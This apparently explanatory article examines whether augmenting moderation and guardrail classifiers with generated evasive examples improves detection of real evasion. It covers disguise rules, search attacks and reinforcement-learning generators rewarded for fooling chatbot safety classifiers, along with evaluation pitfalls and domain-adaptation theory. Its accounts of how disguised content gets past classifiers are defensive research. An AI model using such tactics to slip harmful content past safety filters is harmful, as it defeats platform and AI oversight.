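# Does training moderation classifiers on generated evasive examples help against real evasion?

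## How moderation classifiers are trained on generated evasive examples

Content moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, such as abuse, pornography, scams and spam. Large platforms receive far more material than people can read, so much of this work is done by moderation classifiers, which are models that detect whether a post, prompt or image breaks a content policy. They learn from examples that people have labelled as violating or harmless, and commercial products usually add hand-written rules, such as lists of banned words. Many of these classifiers were versions of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. Platforms have since moved towards large language models, according to *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study of how well such moderators withstand disguised content.

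When a classifier blocks a post, its author often rewrites it and tries again. People respell words, swap in symbols or slang, or surround the message with harmless text. Evasive content is a post written to get past the classifier while still making sense to readers. People who write it have reasons to persist, since a scam advert, for example, earns nothing until somebody sees it. Each block also helps them work out what the classifier catches, and Jian and colleagues describe users who keep rewording until a version gets through.

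The obvious way to help a classifier catch evasive posts is to train it on evasive examples, but these are in short supply. *Fence* (2026), which describes a way to train small guardrail models for chatbots, identifies the lack of adversarial examples as a major obstacle and describes human labelling as too slow and expensive to remove it. Developers can instead use a generator, which is any automatic procedure that produces evasive examples, from a handful of spelling rules to a large language model. They add its labelled output to the training data, a step known as augmentation, and retrain the classifier. The classifier then typically catches far more of what the generator produces, but it is much less clear whether it also catches more of the evasive content people post. *Fence* warns that generated data may differ from real data in meaning and distribution.

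### What the usual figures measure

Recall is the share of violating items that a classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Clean accuracy is the share of all undisguised test items, violating and harmless, that it classifies correctly. The evasion rate, also called the attack success rate or error finding rate, is the share of violating test items that it misses. On the same set of items, the evasion rate equals 100% minus recall, but researchers tend to compute it only on disguised items.

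A classifier can score well overall and still miss every disguised post. Suppose 100,000 posts arrive, 1,000 of them violate the policy, and 50 of those are disguised. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 900 violating posts and wrongly flags 1,980 harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 97.9%. The 100 violating posts it misses could include all 50 disguised ones, which would be an evasion rate of 100%. More than two thirds of the posts it flags are harmless, because harmless posts are so much more common.

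The false positive rate therefore matters as much as the evasion rate, and augmentation can raise it sharply. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used rules to disguise toxic Chinese sentences and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on just ten examples. Detection of three kinds of disguise rose from 51–73% to 95–99%, but the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. Using twenty or forty examples did no better. Native speakers who checked the model's reading of the disguised texts found that it had misread 43% to 74% of them, depending on the disguise, so it had mostly just become more likely to flag text. On the invented platform above, it would wrongly flag some 30,000 posts in every 100,000.

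Clean accuracy can also fall, though not predictably. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports an experiment that used one adversarial example for every three ordinary ones in training. On Jigsaw, a widely used collection of toxic comments, this augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 points for its successor, RoBERTa. On another dataset, ToxiGen, it raised clean accuracy by a fraction of a point for both models.

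### Where the examples and their labels come from

A generator has to supply a disguised text and a correct label for it. The label is harder to get right, because a small change of wording can change what a text means, and a classifier can't reliably label text written to fool classifiers. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, describe this as the central problem of adversarial text generation, and generators differ considerably in how they deal with it.

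The simplest way to generate evasive examples is rule-based rewriting, which applies a list of transformations, such as respelling an insult, to texts that people have already judged to be violating. The rewritten text keeps the original's label, but this is valid only if people can still read it, so someone has to check. Yang and colleagues used four annotators for validation and discarded rewritten sentences that scored below 3 on a five-point readability scale.

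Searching for edits that fool the classifier requires more access to it. A program makes small edits to a violating text, runs the classifier on each version, and keeps the edits that push the text towards a "harmless" verdict. Some versions of this method need the classifier's internals, while others need only a large number of its outputs. The label again comes from the original text, on the assumption that small edits don't change the meaning. This assumption is unreliable for text, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, cite studies in which the meaning changed in around 40% of cases. They also ran two well-known search methods against a BERT abuse classifier. The searches fooled it on 65.0% and 47.8% of attempts and took roughly 600 and 70 times as long as rule-based rewriting. Sinha and colleagues object that human attackers make much larger edits than these methods allow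 and learn from each other's successes.

Language models can rewrite an entire post or write a new one, if they don't refuse to write harmful text. Developers usually label the output according to the prompt, so they label any response to a request for a violating example as violating. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open models, each of which received the definition of a risk and wrote pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless but easy to confuse with it. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) does something similar for misleading commercial content, with a catalogue of scenarios that includes both misleading offers that look honest and honest offers that look misleading. The harmless examples in such sets are meant to reduce false positives.

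Developers can also use a second model to check whether the harm survived the rewriting. Jian and colleagues do this in a benchmark, where one model rewrites a text, the moderator under test responds, and another model scores whether the harmful intent is still recognisable. They compared the scoring model's judgements with human judgements on texts that had got past the moderator. People agreed with 83.8% of the model's judgements that the harm had survived, and most of the disagreements overall were cases where the model missed harm that people saw. This is tolerable for a benchmark, but if the model's judgements were used as training labels, about one in six of the examples marked violating would be wrongly labelled.

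A generator can also imitate past human attacks. Sinha and colleagues did this with as few as 500 attacks and included the intended label in the generator's input.

The most elaborate generators learn from the classifier's mistakes by reinforcement learning, a method of training a model through rewards. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, pair a language model with a classifier that screens text going into and out of chatbots. The generator takes a seed text with a known label $y$ and writes a new version $\tilde{x}$. Its reward is

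$$r = -\log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the classifier is 99% sure of the right answer, the reward is about 0.01. If it gives the right answer only a 1% chance, the reward is about 4.6. In practice the authors train on pairs, with a text that fooled the classifier as the preferred output and one that did not as the rejected output. They add only the misclassified texts to the training data, retrain the classifier from scratch, and repeat.

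Here too the label comes from the seed text, with separate prompts for safe and unsafe seeds. If the generator rewrites a harmful text into a harmless one, the new text is still labelled harmful, so the classifier is marked wrong for correctly passing it. The generator is then rewarded, and the mislabelled example enters the training data. Deng and colleagues add filtering and self-judgement steps, which may catch some of these cases. In a related design, *CHILLGuard* (2026), the generator scores the quality of its own examples from 1 to 5, so the check is limited by the generator's own judgement. Industrial developers also train on disguised and rewritten examples. Alibaba's *Yuvion LLM* (2026) does this, although there the reinforcement learning trains the moderator.

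### MTTM, step by step

The 2023 paper on MTTM (metamorphic testing for textual content moderation), a rule-based generator, describes each step from real messages to retrained model, though the BERT classifier it used is now dated. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is hard to specify case by case. The tester instead specifies how two outputs should relate. For MTTM, if the moderation software flags a message, it should also flag a disguised version that people can still read.

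Wang and colleagues first studied how people disguise toxic messages, using 2,000 messages from four existing collections: hateful tweets, phone text messages from a British forum where users report spam, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive sentences from the Chinese internet. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic and whether its author had deliberately disguised it to get past moderation. By majority vote, they labeled 1,476 messages toxic and 121 of those disguised, about 8%. The annotators inferred intent from the text, and the procedure did not establish whether any of the 121 had got past a moderator.

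MTTM derives eleven rewriting rules from these 121 messages. Six change characters, four change whole words, and one adds harmless text around the message. Some rules have much more evidence behind them than others. Respelling a word by its sound accounts for 44 of the disguised messages (36.4%), while the rarest tactic accounts for one (0.8%). MTTM applies most of its rules to a fixed list of the twenty words most characteristic of each dataset's toxic texts.

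The first test ran the rewritten messages through existing moderators, using only messages that the moderator had flagged in their original form. The most successful rule got 83.9% of its rewritten messages past Google's Perspective. The highest rate against an academic abuse classifier was 91.2%. One rule fooled none of the systems and was excluded from the results.

Wang and colleagues split 24,802 tweets into training, validation and test sets in a 6:2:2 ratio and fine-tuned BERT to detect abuse. They ran MTTM against this classifier, randomly picked 300 of the generated messages it had misclassified, labelled them all toxic, and added them to the training set, about one new example for every fifty original ones. They retrained with the same settings and ran MTTM against the new classifier.

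| What the rules change | Evasion rate before retraining | Evasion rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 43.9–71.3% | 0.0–3.0% |
| Whole words | 62.5–76.2% | 2.0–5.9% |
| Surrounding text | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Several rules combined | 81.4% | 3.5% |

For one of the character rules, the evasion rate fell from 71.3% to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.2%, or around 15 tweets in a test set of about 5,000. The MTTM paper concludes that its test cases improve the robustness of academic moderation models. The researchers expect the same of commercial models, which they could not retrain.

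The result is impressive for only 300 added examples. But the test after retraining used the same program that had produced those examples, with the same rules and the same way of choosing words. Both the test and the 300 additions also contained only toxic messages, so a classifier that had learned to flag anything oddly spelt would have scored a perfect 0%. Accuracy on clean tweets changed little, which suggests the classifier was not simply flagging all odd spelling, since ordinary tweets contain plenty of it. This is weak evidence, however, because Wang and colleagues tested no harmless messages with the same disguises and reported no false positive rate. Two years later, Yang and colleagues had a serious problem with false positives.

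The evidence that MTTM's output resembles real evasion comes partly from the origin of its rules and partly from a rating exercise. Two annotators rated 1,100 generated messages, a hundred per rule, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.51 for whether the messages were still toxic and 4.12 for whether real users might use such a disguise, and the annotators agreed closely with each other. But a plausible disguise can still be rare, and the mix of tactics in the 300 training examples depends on which messages fooled BERT rather than on how often the pilot study found each tactic.

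### The same design for images and sound

The same group built an image counterpart, OASIS, for people who post a picture of text instead of typing it. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Annotators marked 240 of them as toxic and deliberately disguised, and the group derived 21 rules from these. Of the disguised images, 46.3% have marks drawn over the writing. Seven of the 21 rules are each based on a single image.

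The classifier in this case has two parts, a program that reads the text out of the image and a BERT model that judges the text. Retraining both on 1,000 generated images that had fooled the system cut the evasion rate from 100% to 10% for one rule and from 100% to 36% for the rule with the smallest drop. The paper describes accuracy on the original test data as "on par" and gives no figure. The test after retraining again consisted of the generator's own output, and the evidence for realism was again ratings, this time from twenty crowd workers who gave 210 images an average of 4.05.

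*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) followed two years later with a version for audio. It derived 14 rules from recordings and improved on the earlier work by applying them to harmless clips as well as toxic ones, for both training and testing. The results can therefore show whether a classifier has merely learned to flag distorted sound. The evasion rate for insults ranged from 20% to 100% before retraining, depending on the rule, and from 0% to 40% after it, although the abstract reports "nearly 0%". Error rates on harmless clips were 5% or less before retraining and 10% or less after it. Most of these figures come from about 20 clips each, so a single clip changes them by five percentage points. Here too, the training and test clips came from the same generator.

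All three teams wrote their rules from messages, images or recordings that people had disguised themselves, but none of the three papers reports how the retrained classifier did on that material. Such a test would not have been fully independent, because the rules came from it. The fall from 71.3% to zero could mean that the classifier learned to read through disguises, or only that it learned to recognise MTTM's output. Only a test on disguised posts from another source could show which.

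## What would count as an improvement on real evasive content

The most important source of real evasive content is the platform where the classifier will run. Real evasive traffic is the evasive content users post there, in the proportions they post it. Augmentation works if it makes the classifier catch more of this traffic without flagging more harmless posts.

Measuring this takes two versions of a classifier whose training differs only in the generated examples. Most classifiers give each post a score and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. The tester sets each version's threshold at the point where it wrongly flags the same share $\alpha$ of harmless posts, say 1%. If $R_0(\alpha)$ is then the recall on real evasive traffic without generated examples in training, and $R_1(\alpha)$ the recall with them, the improvement is

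$$\Delta = R_1(\alpha) - R_0(\alpha).$$

A gain on generated examples transfers if it also appears on evasive content from another source, and $\Delta$ measures transfer to real traffic. To measure it, people have to label many posts, because evasive posts are rare in live traffic. The sample has to be random, because flagged or reported posts leave out most of what the classifier missed.

Users also disguise posts in many ways, and augmentation may help with some and not others. If tactic $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the evasive traffic, and augmentation changes recall on it by $\Delta_k$, then

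$$\Delta = \sum_k \pi_k \Delta_k.$$

The gain on a generated test set is the same kind of sum, but its shares depend on how somebody built the generator.

### An example with four tactics

Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of examples of two evasion tactics, A and B, and people on a platform use both but mostly use C and D.

| Tactic | Recall before | Recall after | Share of generated test set | Share of real evasive traffic |
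|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 0% | 30% |

On the generated test set, recall rises from 35% to 92.5%, a gain of 57.5 points. On real evasive traffic, it rises from 38.5% to 47.75%, a gain of 9.25 points, about a sixth as much. Tactic B adds 7.5 points to the overall gain on real traffic and A adds 3.25, while D subtracts 1.5. A team that looked only at the total would miss that the classifier got worse at catching D, which is nearly a third of the traffic.

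These figures assume that the generator's version of tactic A is as hard to catch as one a person wrote, which favors the generator. If recall on users' own posts instead rose only from 30% to 50% for A and from 40% to 55% for B, the gain on real traffic would be 1.75 points, while the generated test set would still show 57.5.

### Gains on other test sets

Researchers can calculate the same difference on material that is easier to get. The easiest to get is fresh output from the generator that supplied the training examples, which MTTM used. Output from a second generator is a harder test, because a classifier that has only memorised the first generator's quirks should fail it, although the output of both generators can share quirks that human writing lacks.

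Texts from people whom researchers recruit to fool a classifier are even closer to real evasive content, because these people can invent disguises that no program would produce. Unlike real evaders, however, they don't need to reach an audience, and their mix of tactics may not match the mix on a platform.

Users who have adapted to the new classifier are another separate case. In the example, people who find A and B blocked might switch to D, leaving traffic that is half C and half D. The retrained classifier would catch 32.5% of this traffic, while the old one would catch 35% of it and caught 38.5% before anybody switched. Retraining might also make some scammers give up altogether, but recall wouldn't show this benefit because they would no longer be in the data.

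No fixed test set can measure this reaction. Sinha and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on later rounds of human attacks, but those attackers had been working against other models, and the paper lists the lack of fresh attacks as a limitation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) similarly distinguishes testing a classifier of malicious prompts on an unseen dataset, which measures how it copes with different data, from adaptive attacks, which measure how it copes with an opponent who responds to it.

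### Equal false positive rates

Retraining can raise recall without making a classifier better at telling violating posts from harmless ones. Suppose its scores for harmless posts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for disguised violating posts follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5. A threshold that flags 2% of the harmless posts catches 29% of the disguised ones. If retraining adds 1 to every score and the threshold stays the same, recall rises to 67%, but the false positive rate rises to 15%. The classifier still ranks the posts in the same order, so lowering the old threshold by 1 would have had the same effect.

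Shifts this large do happen. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrail probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

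AUROC, a common summary of classifier quality, would not have shown this at all. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it doesn't depend on any threshold. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. Shire and Kim fixed the problem easily by resetting the thresholds using stored harmless prompts, which brought the average false positive rate back to within a few percent of its target.

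Shire and Kim changed the model beneath the classifier but not the classifier itself. Retraining the classifier has a similar effect, according to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), which describes security software. The paper's method recalibrates every release on harmless samples so that a given threshold keeps the same false positive rate. Default thresholds are not a substitute for this recalibration. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, reports that neural detectors at common threshold settings often had false positive rates above 10%, and never below 1%.

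*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies false alarms in software that looks for hazards on construction sites. It counts a change to the model as an improvement only if the change beats what moving the original model's threshold could achieve. This is a good rule for moderation too, where it means plotting the old classifier's recall at every false positive rate and checking whether the retrained one lies above that curve.

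The comparison also has to use a false positive rate that a platform could accept. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors separated harmful from harmless prompts reasonably well overall but did poorly at strict false positive rates. In an extreme case from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a moderation model that reasons before its verdict kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Nearly all its scores were 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. An improvement at a false positive rate of 10% might therefore be absent at 1%.

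The harmless posts used to set the threshold should come from the platform itself. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) measures each detector's false positive rate again on separate data, because a threshold set on one harmless population may give a different rate on another.

### Disguised harmless text

Even when classifiers are compared at the same false positive rate on ordinary posts, one can score well by treating disguise as a sign of harm. Suppose 0.5% of a platform's harmless posts contain odd spellings or symbols. A classifier that flagged every post with these features would use only half of a 1% false positive allowance, and it would catch every violating post that has them. It would be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the content is harmful.

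To detect this, a tester can disguise harmless items in the same way as the violating ones, as the audio study did. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text with altered characters, pairs each disguised condition with a matched original. It reports how the disguise changes the share of harmful texts that the moderator misses and the share of acceptable texts that it flags. If augmentation reduces misses without increasing false alarms, the classifier has probably learned to recognize harmful text despite the disguise. If false alarms also rise, the result resembles that of Yang and colleagues.

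Disguised harmless texts belong in a separate test set. They are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the overall false positive rate much, but their writers will notice if the platform keeps removing their posts.

### More training and more data

Augmentation usually makes training longer, and longer training can help by itself. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, suspected that this explained many published gains. They retrained BERT without augmentation, but let training run longer and tuned the settings better. On one dataset of short commands, the score without augmentation rose from the 48.6 reported in earlier work to 66.8.

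They then compared augmentation methods with two controls. "Copy" repeats the original examples, and "Perfect" adds unused real ones. The table gives scores averaged over five text classification tasks, from 15 runs each.

| Added to the training data | Score from 10 original examples | Score from 20 original examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies of the originals | 51.0 | 57.6 |
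| Edited or paraphrased originals (six older methods) | 48.8–51.1 | 56.0–57.8 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, which saw three samples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Extra real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

The older methods did no better than copying. Examples that a language model wrote from scratch helped, though less than real ones. These experiments used tiny training sets and no evasive content, so they don't show that gains against evasion are also a side effect of longer training. But a study would need a control like Copy to rule that out.

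Extra training could explain more of the gains in some experiments than in others. MTTM's additions lengthened training by only about 2%, so extra training can hardly explain its large gains. It is a more plausible explanation for Sinha and colleagues' results, since one of their best used 850,000 generated examples, compared with about 17,000 human ones. As a control, they kept training on the human attacks alone. Accuracy started at 40.8% and never got higher, while training on generated attacks reached 42.2%. Both figures moved up and down by several points between checkpoints, so the difference is weak evidence that the generated attacks helped. The control also covered only the first round of attacks, while the paper's main claim is about later rounds.

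The test also needs to control for the amount of training data, because almost any new examples might have helped. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier researchers had paid people to make small edits to 1,700 examples so that the correct answer changed, bringing the set to 8,300. Models trained on the full set did better on unfamiliar text than models trained on the 1,700 originals. But they did no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, and did worse on sentences with added negation. The edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct word sequences as the ordinary one, which may be why it was no more useful.

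People made those edits, so the experiment is not direct evidence about generators, but the same design works for moderation. If 300 ordinary labelled posts raise recall on evasive traffic as much as 300 generated ones do, the disguises in the generated posts contributed nothing. A tester can also run the test with 300 real evasive posts to find out how much of the achievable gain the generated posts provide.

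### Chance and time

Two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different classifiers because the random starting point and the order of examples differ. If each version is trained only once, a lucky run can look like an improvement. Huang and colleagues trained each model 20 times and drew five different samples of ordinary data. Sinha and colleagues used three runs. Their best method raised AUROC on the last round of hate speech attacks from 0.77 to 0.79, but the standard error of the new figure was 0.018, about as large as the gain.

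Repeating the training doesn't help if the test set is too small. With 121 disguised messages, as in the MTTM pilot study, a recall of 40% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is as large as the gain in the four-tactic example. Running both classifiers on the same posts and counting the ones where they disagree gives a more precise comparison, but detecting a small change on a rare tactic would still require many more examples.

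Test posts should also be newer than anything in the training data, including the posts used to design the generator. People copy each other's disguises and repeat the same scams, so randomly splitting one month's posts can put near-copies of a message in both the training and test sets. A classifier could then score well by memorising campaigns. A later test set removes most of these copies and includes newer tactics. Testing on a data source left out of training similarly helps prevent a classifier from scoring well by memorising a source's quirks.

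### Effective robustness

A retrained classifier might also catch more evasive posts simply because it has become better at moderation in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem for image classifiers by comparing accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on a shifted one, which differs systematically from the training data. A model that scores 90% on the standard set and 76% on the shifted set is more accurate on both than a model that scores 80% and 75%, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the other model.

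Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. Across 78 ordinary models, the two followed a nearly straight line on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. This line gives a baseline $\beta$, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is whatever it achieves beyond that:

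$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

They also defined relative robustness, $\tau$, as the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns model $f$ into $f'$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

$\tau$ is the same comparison as $\Delta$, with accuracy in place of recall. A useful intervention needs both $\rho$ and $\tau$ to be positive. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points and an average $\tau$ of −8.5 points. They were more accurate on those frames than expected from their poor standard accuracy, but less accurate than they would have been without that training.

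Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions, some with synthetic changes such as added blur or noise and others with unmodified images from new sources. Robustness to the synthetic changes hardly predicted robustness to the natural ones. Robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of a standard test set, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and it did not help reliably. If moderation behaves the same way, a classifier's score on generated evasive examples would barely predict its performance on real ones.

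Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion. They collected 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects that classifiers had learned from photographs. Two kinds of synthetic augmentation together cut the error rate on these images from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs barely changed (7.9% to 8.0%). Taori and colleagues analysed the same data in a later version of their paper and also found substantial effective robustness (11.2 points). But augmentation gave little help when classifiers trained on North American shop fronts were tested on French ones. Augmentation seems to help when the artificial changes resemble the real ones, as the changes of texture did for the renditions. Generated disguised posts may likewise help only when they resemble real ones.

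A later paper, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), showed that the choice of standard test set can reverse the effective robustness ranking of two groups of models. A model trained on data that differs from the standard test set does relatively badly on that test, so the baseline predicts a low score on the shifted test, and the model looks robust when it exceeds that prediction. On one shifted test set, a group of models had an apparent advantage of 3.91 points, which shrank to 0.56 when the baseline used test sets matching both kinds of training data. An augmented moderation classifier is also trained on different data, so its effective robustness could be overestimated for the same reason.

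Apparent robustness can come from having seen similar examples in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found this in CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images. CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and other renditions depended heavily on whether its training data had included renditions. A moderation classifier may likewise do well on a tactic it has seen in training, which is useful but no reason to expect it to do well on a new one.

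The relation between standard and shifted accuracy isn't always a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that it bends into a moon shape when the training data contain a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears so often because most shifted test sets don't include the kind of change that would make a shortcut fail. Averages can also hide these failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets, some containing more than half of a shifted test set, in which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. An average would hide the failure on tactic D in the example in the same way, so evaluations should report recall for each tactic.

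Wrong labels can even reverse the positive relation between standard and shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label. When they added heavy label noise and trained the models until they had memorised it, models with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The relation stayed positive with clean labels, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the noise. The noise probability was 50%, probably higher than in most augmented datasets, but the result is a reason to check the labels on generated examples before trusting a good score on ordinary posts.

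$\Delta$ remains what matters most to a platform, and effective robustness helps explain it. A gain from better moderation in general is still useful, but there may be simpler ways to get it than building a generator.

### How to read a result

Each reading below assumes that the test sets are large enough and that the result holds across repeated runs.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Recall rises on the generator's own output, and nobody has tested anything else | The classifier recognises that output; transfer is unknown |
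| Recall also rises on another generator's output, but not on texts that people disguised | The classifier has learned features that the generators have in common |
| Recall rises on recruited attackers' texts, but not on real evasive traffic | The classifier copes with some human disguises, but users post other tactics or other versions |
| The gain disappears at equal false positive rates | Retraining had the same effect as a lower threshold |
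| Recall rises, and so do false alarms on disguised harmless text | The classifier treats disguise itself as a violation |
| Extra training on the old data brings the same gain | The original classifier needed more training |
| The same number of ordinary real posts brings the same gain | More data helped, and the generated disguises added nothing |
| Recall on real evasive traffic rises only as much as recall on undisguised posts predicts | The classifier is better in general, with no special skill at disguises |
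| Recall on later real evasive traffic rises at equal false positive rates, by more than in any control | The gain transfers |
| Recall on real evasive traffic rises at first, then falls after deployment | Users have probably changed tactics; running the old classifier on the new posts would show whether any advantage remains |

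## Why gains on generated examples may or may not carry over

In domain adaptation, a model learns from one distribution of data, the source, and has to work on another, the target. Here the source is the generator's disguised posts, harmful and harmless, and the target is the disguised posts that people write. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves an upper limit on such a model's error on the target.

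### The bound, term by term

Let $e_S(h)$ be the share of source posts that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, and $e_T(h)$ the share of target posts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the family that training chooses from satisfies

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

The source error $e_S(h)$ is the error on the generator's own output, which augmentation reliably lowers.

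Half the divergence, $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}$, is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on generated posts and how often they disagree on real ones. Suppose one classifier relies on meaning, another flags odd spelling, and both label every generated post correctly. Training on those posts then gives no reason to prefer either one. If they disagree on 40% of real posts, $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}$ is at least 0.4.

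The square-root term accounts for the error in using $m$ unlabelled posts of each kind to estimate the divergence. It grows with $v$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, $e_S + e_T$, that any single classifier in the family can reach. It is large if the two sets of labels conflict, for example because the generator's prompts define harassment more broadly than the platform does.

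To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. On real posts, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on generated posts by at most half the divergence. On generated posts, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

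Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source from target. If it misclassifies 10% of the generated posts and 10% of the real ones, the divergence is at least $2(1 - 0.1 - 0.1) = 1.6$. The bound includes half of this, 0.8, so it can't rule out an error of 80%. But the second classifier may rely on a difference that is irrelevant to moderation. If every generated post ended in a full stop and no real post did, this classifier would tell them apart perfectly, while a moderation classifier that ignored punctuation would lose no accuracy from the difference.

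The bound isn't useful in practice. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments on Amazon reviews with simple classifiers that use 1,600 words and word pairs, for which $v$ is 1,601. With 5,000 posts of each kind, the square-root term alone would be about 9.7, although the error can't exceed 1. With a million of each, the term would still be about 0.86. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires labelled target data, and a team with enough of that would have little need for the generator.

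Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four more practical bounds on two image tasks chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 1 at first, and using part of the training data to tighten the analysis made only some of them informative. They also assumed overlap, meaning that anything that can occur in the target data can also occur in the source data. In moderation, this would require the generator to have some chance of producing every kind of disguise that people use.

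A bound this loose doesn't show that augmentation fails, since the true error can be far below it. It also applies to the error of one classifier, whereas $\Delta$ is a difference between two classifiers and can't be determined from upper bounds on their errors.

The theory is more useful as a rough guide. In the review experiments, training on more distant product categories led to higher error. An approximate version of the bound also suggested that any amount of source data was best ignored once there were more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews. That figure is specific to small linear classifiers, but a team with plenty of labelled real evasive posts should check whether generated ones still help.

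### Four ways a gain can fail to transfer

A generator may lack tactics that people use, as the one in the four-tactic example lacked C and D. It can also cover a tactic too narrowly. If it always changes one character per word while people change three or four, the classifier may learn to undo single changes and still miss most real posts. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, saw this with attacks on image classifiers. When they kept the size of the changes fixed during training, the network resisted only changes of that size, so they varied the size at random.

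The classifier may learn to recognize the generator's writing habits rather than the violation. Suppose a language model begins most of its scam adverts with the same greeting, and the developer adds 1,000 of them to the training data. The greeting now strongly predicts a violation. Recall is close to 100% on new scam adverts from that model but doesn't change on those written by people, and harmless posts with the greeting get flagged. Adding harmless examples from the same model removes this shortcut if they contain the greeting equally often, but not if the prompts for harmful and harmless text produce different habits.

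Wrong labels are a third problem, and selecting examples that evade the classifier makes them more common. A generator can most easily get a scam advert past a classifier by removing the scam. Suppose a generator rewrites 1,000 violating posts and removes the harm from 100 of them. The classifier correctly passes those 100, and also passes 10% of the 900 that are still harmful. A developer who keeps only the posts that got through has 190 examples labelled as violations, and 53% of the labels are wrong. If the classifier improves and passes only 2% of the harmful posts, the share of wrong labels rises to 85%. Real evaders avoid this mistake because a post without the harm is no use to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spammer whose message links to malware and has no purpose without the link.

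Training on one evasion tactic can also make a classifier miss another. Suppose a classifier flags posts that score above 1.0, and a post in coded slang scores 1.1. After training on generated posts full of symbols, the classifier gives higher scores to anything with symbols, including harmless posts. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the developer raises the threshold to 1.2. The classifier now misses the slang post, which still scores 1.1.

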